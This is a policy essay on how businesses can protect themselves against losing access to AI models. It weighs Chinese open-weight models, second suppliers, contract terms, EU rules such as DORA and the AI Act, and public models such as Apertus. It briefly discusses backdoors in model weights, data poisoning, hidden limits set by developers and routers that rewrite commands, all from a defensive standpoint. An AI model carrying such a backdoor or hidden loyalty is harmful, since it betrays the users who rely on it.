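The best open-weight models are Chinese, so users who want to be independent of American developers usually have to trust a Chinese one. In November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party jointly warned against relying on Chinese models. They compared the models with network equipment from Huawei and ZTE. Small American carriers bought that equipment because it was cheap, and Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to replace it. A model is harder to trace than network equipment because a company can adapt it, rename it and build it into other products. The committees also say that China's government supports loss-making developers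 to create lasting dependence, and that the developers have begun to charge users who depend on them. Some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms.

The point about licences is strongest for future versions. A company can usually keep using a copy it obtained under a permissive licence, although it may have to pay for the next model or stay on an old one. The comparison with Huawei is also imperfect, because network equipment needs updates from its maker, while a model on a company's own server can run without ever contacting its developer. But a backdoor wouldn't need that contact either, and users who have the weights can look for one but can't be sure of finding it.

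A customer who uses GLM-5.2 through the service hosted by its Chinese developer, Z.ai, instead of downloading it depends on Z.ai much as a Claude customer depends on Anthropic, and is also exposed to any orders the Chinese government gives Z.ai. CAISI downloaded the model and ran it on its own servers, and it cautions that Z.ai's service might give different results.

Chinese models can also be politically slanted. CAISI found in 2025 that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives as American models did. It also found that an earlier Kimi model's censorship varied with the language of the question, so a buyer who tested it only in English might have misjudged it. Slant and censorship matter far more to a news service than to someone sorting invoices.

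CAISI is not neutral, since it belongs to the Commerce Department, whose secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented the 2025 results as proof that "American AI dominates". But CAISI also published GLM-5.2's good results, and the British institute's estimates of the gap in hacking are similar. *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the Global Times, quoted Chinese experts who attributed talk of an American ban to fear of losing a technological monopoly. The Global Times is state-run, so it is not neutral either.

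Washington or Beijing could cut off the supply of new models. Lawfare's *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* reported in July that Washington was preparing action against Chinese AI companies and that Beijing was apparently considering export restrictions. By mid-October the United States was restricting government purchases but had imposed no general ban (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*). An export ban would leave existing copies running. A ban on use would be worse for businesses because they could no longer lawfully run copies that still worked.

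### A second supplier

A contract with a second developer protects a customer only if the customer's work runs properly on that developer's model. The new model may interpret the same instructions differently, refuse different requests, choose other tools, or format its answers in ways the customer's software can't read. The customer has to check all of this, along with speed, cost and the second developer's rules on storing data.

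Checking the quality of the answers can take the longest. Suppose an insurer's current model handles 95% of claims correctly, and the insurer wants to know whether its replacement handles only 92%. With the usual 5% limit on false alarms, the insurer would need about 1,050 claims per model for an 80% chance of detecting a drop of that size. At three minutes a claim, an expert would need more than 50 hours to mark the new model's answers. Giving both models the same claims can reduce the number needed. The insurer can also reuse the marked claims to test the next model, so the first switch takes the most work.

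The company in the earlier example pays $10,000 a month and would spend $120,000 to move to another model. It could spend the $120,000 in advance and keep the second model ready. Suppose a sudden cut-off would otherwise cost it $1 million in lost business as well as the $120,000. Preparing in advance is then worthwhile if the chance of a cut-off over the next two years is above about 11% (120,000 ÷ 1,120,000). It may be worthwhile at a lower risk, because being able to leave quickly would also help the company refuse a price rise. Most executives in IBM's survey said they would accept a 20% cost increase, but for this company that comes to $48,000 over two years, well short of the $120,000 it would need.

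Wright describes a cheaper approach that IBM recommends. An organisation sorts its AI systems by how much losing each one would harm it, and pays for alternatives only where the harm would be serious. A hospital might keep a tested backup for the system that prioritises emergency patients but not for the one that drafts newsletters.

Two suppliers may still fail together. Suppose each has a 2% chance a year of a long cut-off for its own reasons, and there is a 1% chance a year of an event that stops both, such as a failure at their shared cloud company or an order from their shared government. With one supplier, the annual risk of having none available is about 3%. A second reduces it to about 1.04%, and a third to just over 1%. After the second supplier, the customer gains much more from choosing a different cloud or country than from adding a third supplier that shares both. This is hard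 for customers who need the strongest models, which are all American.

A second supplier helps less when different developers' models make the same mistakes. Corrigan (2025), in *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, warns that the American industry could become a "digital monoculture" of nearly identical systems. If two models give the same wrong answer, a customer may become more confident in it.

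### Contracts and promises

A notice period gives customers time to move. Anthropic's published policy is to give at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model, but more than half of the executives in IBM's survey expected a move to take much longer. A bank that needs nine months to move should negotiate for that much notice before it builds anything on the model, when its bargaining position is much stronger.

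A contract can also fix the model version. Developers already sell dated versions of some models through their APIs, and these should keep the same weights until they are retired. A customer who has tested one doesn't have to worry that an update will behave differently. But a fixed version may still sit behind filters that the developer changes, and without attestation the customer has to take the developer's word that the weights are the same. A fixed version also lacks any safety improvements in later versions.

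If the developer breaks its promise, the customer may recover little. Suppose the contract limits compensation to one year's fees, a common kind of clause. The company that pays $10,000 a month could recover at most $120,000 of its $1 million loss, and only after proving the breach. Contracts also commonly excuse a supplier when the law forbids it to provide the service, as the American order did with Fable 5.

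Some software buyers protect themselves by having the supplier deposit its source code with a third party, which releases the code if the supplier goes bankrupt or abandons the product. A developer could deposit a model's weights in the same way. The deposit would have to include the software that runs the model, and the customer would need suitable computers and people who could operate them. Developers have good reason to refuse, since every extra copy is another target for thieves. A third party that ran the model for customers without releasing the weights would reduce this risk. The third party should also be in another country if the customer is worried about government orders.

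Google sells Gemini on servers that customers keep in their own buildings and can run without an internet connection. These customers are much less exposed to a sudden shutdown, but they still need Google for new versions and support.

In November 2025, Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. This makes retirement reversible, but Anthropic did not promise to keep the models running, and said that the cost of doing so grows roughly in proportion to the number of models. Users can therefore regain access to a retired model only if Anthropic decides to bring it back. In August 2025, xAI published the weights of Grok 2.5, its best model of 2024, so anyone with enough hardware can keep running that model whatever xAI decides. Outdated models are easier for developers to publish because rivals learn less from them.

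### What the law requires

The EU's Data Act has applied since 12 September 2025 and covers cloud services, probably including most hosted AI products. It lets customers leave with no more than two months' notice. The old supplier then normally has 30 days to complete the transfer, and must keep the service going in the meantime. From 12 January 2027 it cannot charge for switching.

These rules help customers take their data with them. They don't entitle customers to the model, which the supplier can protect as a trade secret, or make their instructions work equally well on another model. If fees and data transfer account for $10,000 of the $120,000 moving cost in the earlier example, eliminating those costs would lower the surcharge the developer could impose from $5,000 a month to about $4,600. The rules also apply to customers who want to leave, so they would not have stopped Anthropic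 from dropping Windsurf.

Banks, insurers and other financial firms in the EU have stricter duties under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since 17 January 2025. They must keep a register of their technology contracts, consider whether they rely too much on one supplier, and have tested plans for leaving any supplier that supports an important function. Their contracts for such functions must include a transition period during which the supplier continues the service.

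Under DORA, European supervisors also designate critical technology suppliers and inspect them. Their first list, in November 2025, named 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft but not OpenAI or Anthropic. Supervisors could therefore examine the computers a model ran on more easily than the company that trained it. They can recommend changes to a designated supplier and fine it for withholding information, but they can't order it to keep serving a bank. DORA doesn't protect hospitals or law firms.

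The EU's AI Act addresses tampering by requiring developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to give the model and its physical infrastructure adequate protection against cyberattack. This duty has applied since 2 August 2025, but developers of models already on the market by that date have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The European Commission has been able to enforce the duty since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

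The act has a separate rule for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. Their makers must take suitable measures against data poisoning and other attempts to alter how the systems behave. The EU postponed this rule to 2 December 2027 for most such systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The act's cybersecurity duties cover attacks on a system, but they don't stop a developer from retiring a model or making it less useful. The duties on developers of powerful models also don't apply to a small router that only passes messages along.

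Competition law can restore access more directly. On 15 October 2025 Meta, which owns WhatsApp, banned rival AI assistants from the interface that businesses use to reach WhatsApp users, leaving only its own assistant. In March 2026 Meta readmitted them for a fee, which the European Commission considered equivalent to a ban. On 9 June the Commission ordered Meta to restore the old terms, including free access, within five working days and to maintain them until the investigation ends (European Commission, *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp*, 2026). The order can last up to three years, according to MLex's *Meta's interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*. Disobeying it could cost Meta up to 10% of its annual turnover.

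Meta said it would appeal. Its spokesperson complained that the Commission was letting some of the world's largest companies use a paid product for free, according to Morningstar's *Meta Gets EU Antitrust Order to Open WhatsApp to Rival AI Chatbots*. The order protects people's choice of assistant within WhatsApp, but it doesn't oblige the makers of those assistants to keep offering them or leave them unchanged. The remedy is also unusual. The Commission had used this power only once before under the current rules, and it had to find that Meta appeared to be abusing a dominant position and that the harm would be urgent and irreparable. Even this fast procedure took nearly eight months from the announcement of the ban, and a start-up that reached all its customers through WhatsApp might not have survived that long.

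The United States has relied on voluntary promises. On 29 September 2026, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI). Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.

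Auditors could make hidden changes riskier for a developer if they had access to training records, prompts and logs of who altered what. They would be much less useful if they only confirmed that the company had written policies. The accord gives customers no right to notice, compensation or continued service, and no protection from the American government, which was responsible for the largest cut-off so far.

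### Public models

A government can also help pay for a model that no company controls. OpenEuroLLM, a project of 20 European universities, companies and computing centres, began in February 2025 with a budget of €37.4 million, of which €20.6 million comes from the EU. The three-year project is developing open models for the EU's official languages and several others. OpenAI's contract with Oracle is worth several thousand times OpenEuroLLM's budget, although it covers far more than training a few models.

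Switzerland has shown that public institutions can finish such a model. In September 2025 two universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus in versions with 8 and 70 billion parameters. Along with the weights, they published the training methods and details of the data, which few commercial developers do. Outsiders can therefore search the data for poisoned documents, the kind of audit that worked best in the experiments on secret loyalties. Apertus is much weaker than the leading hosted models, so it can replace them only for simpler work.

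If people use a public model through a government website, a minister could still have it restricted or changed. Publishing the weights limits that power, because users who object can run the earlier version elsewhere. A public body also has to keep paying for new versions, or users will drift back to commercial models as the public one falls behind.

### Which remedy helps against which event

The table compares these remedies using cases from earlier sections: the American order against Fable 5, the developers' cut-offs of Windsurf and Cursor, Fable 5's hidden limits, and the routers that rewrote commands. Fable 5's limits were in place from its first day, so freezing the version would have preserved them.

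| Remedy | Government order | Commercial cut-off | Hidden change by the developer | Hidden change by an outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight model on the user's own computers | Yes, unless the law forbids using it | Yes | Yes, for changes after the download | Yes against routers, but not against poisoned data or software |
| Tested second supplier | Yes for most work, and more surely if it is in another country | Yes | Only if the user compares the two models' answers | No, if the same router carries both |
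| Notice period and fixed version | No, because the order overrides the contract | Yes, by giving time to move | Not for Fable 5, but it could help with later changes | No |
| Weights deposited with a third party | Only if the depositary is beyond that government's reach | Yes, if the contract covers this event | Not for Fable 5 | No |
| Attestation or signed answers | No | No | Attestation reveals replaced weights, but not limits present from the start | Yes |
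| Data Act | No | Hardly, since it helps customers who choose to leave | No | No |
| DORA | A bank's exit plan would help it move | Yes for banks, through exit plans and transition periods | No | A little, through checks on suppliers |
| AI Act's cybersecurity duties | No | No | No | At the developer, but not at a router |
| Competition order, as with WhatsApp | No | Only against a dominant company, and after months | No | No |
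| Auditors under the US accord | No | No | Possibly, if they can inspect prompts, filters and weights | Possibly at the developer, but not at a router |
| Public model with published weights | Yes, if it is good enough and runs outside that government's reach | Yes, if it is good enough | Yes, if the user keeps a copy | Yes against routers, and open data makes poisoning easier to find |
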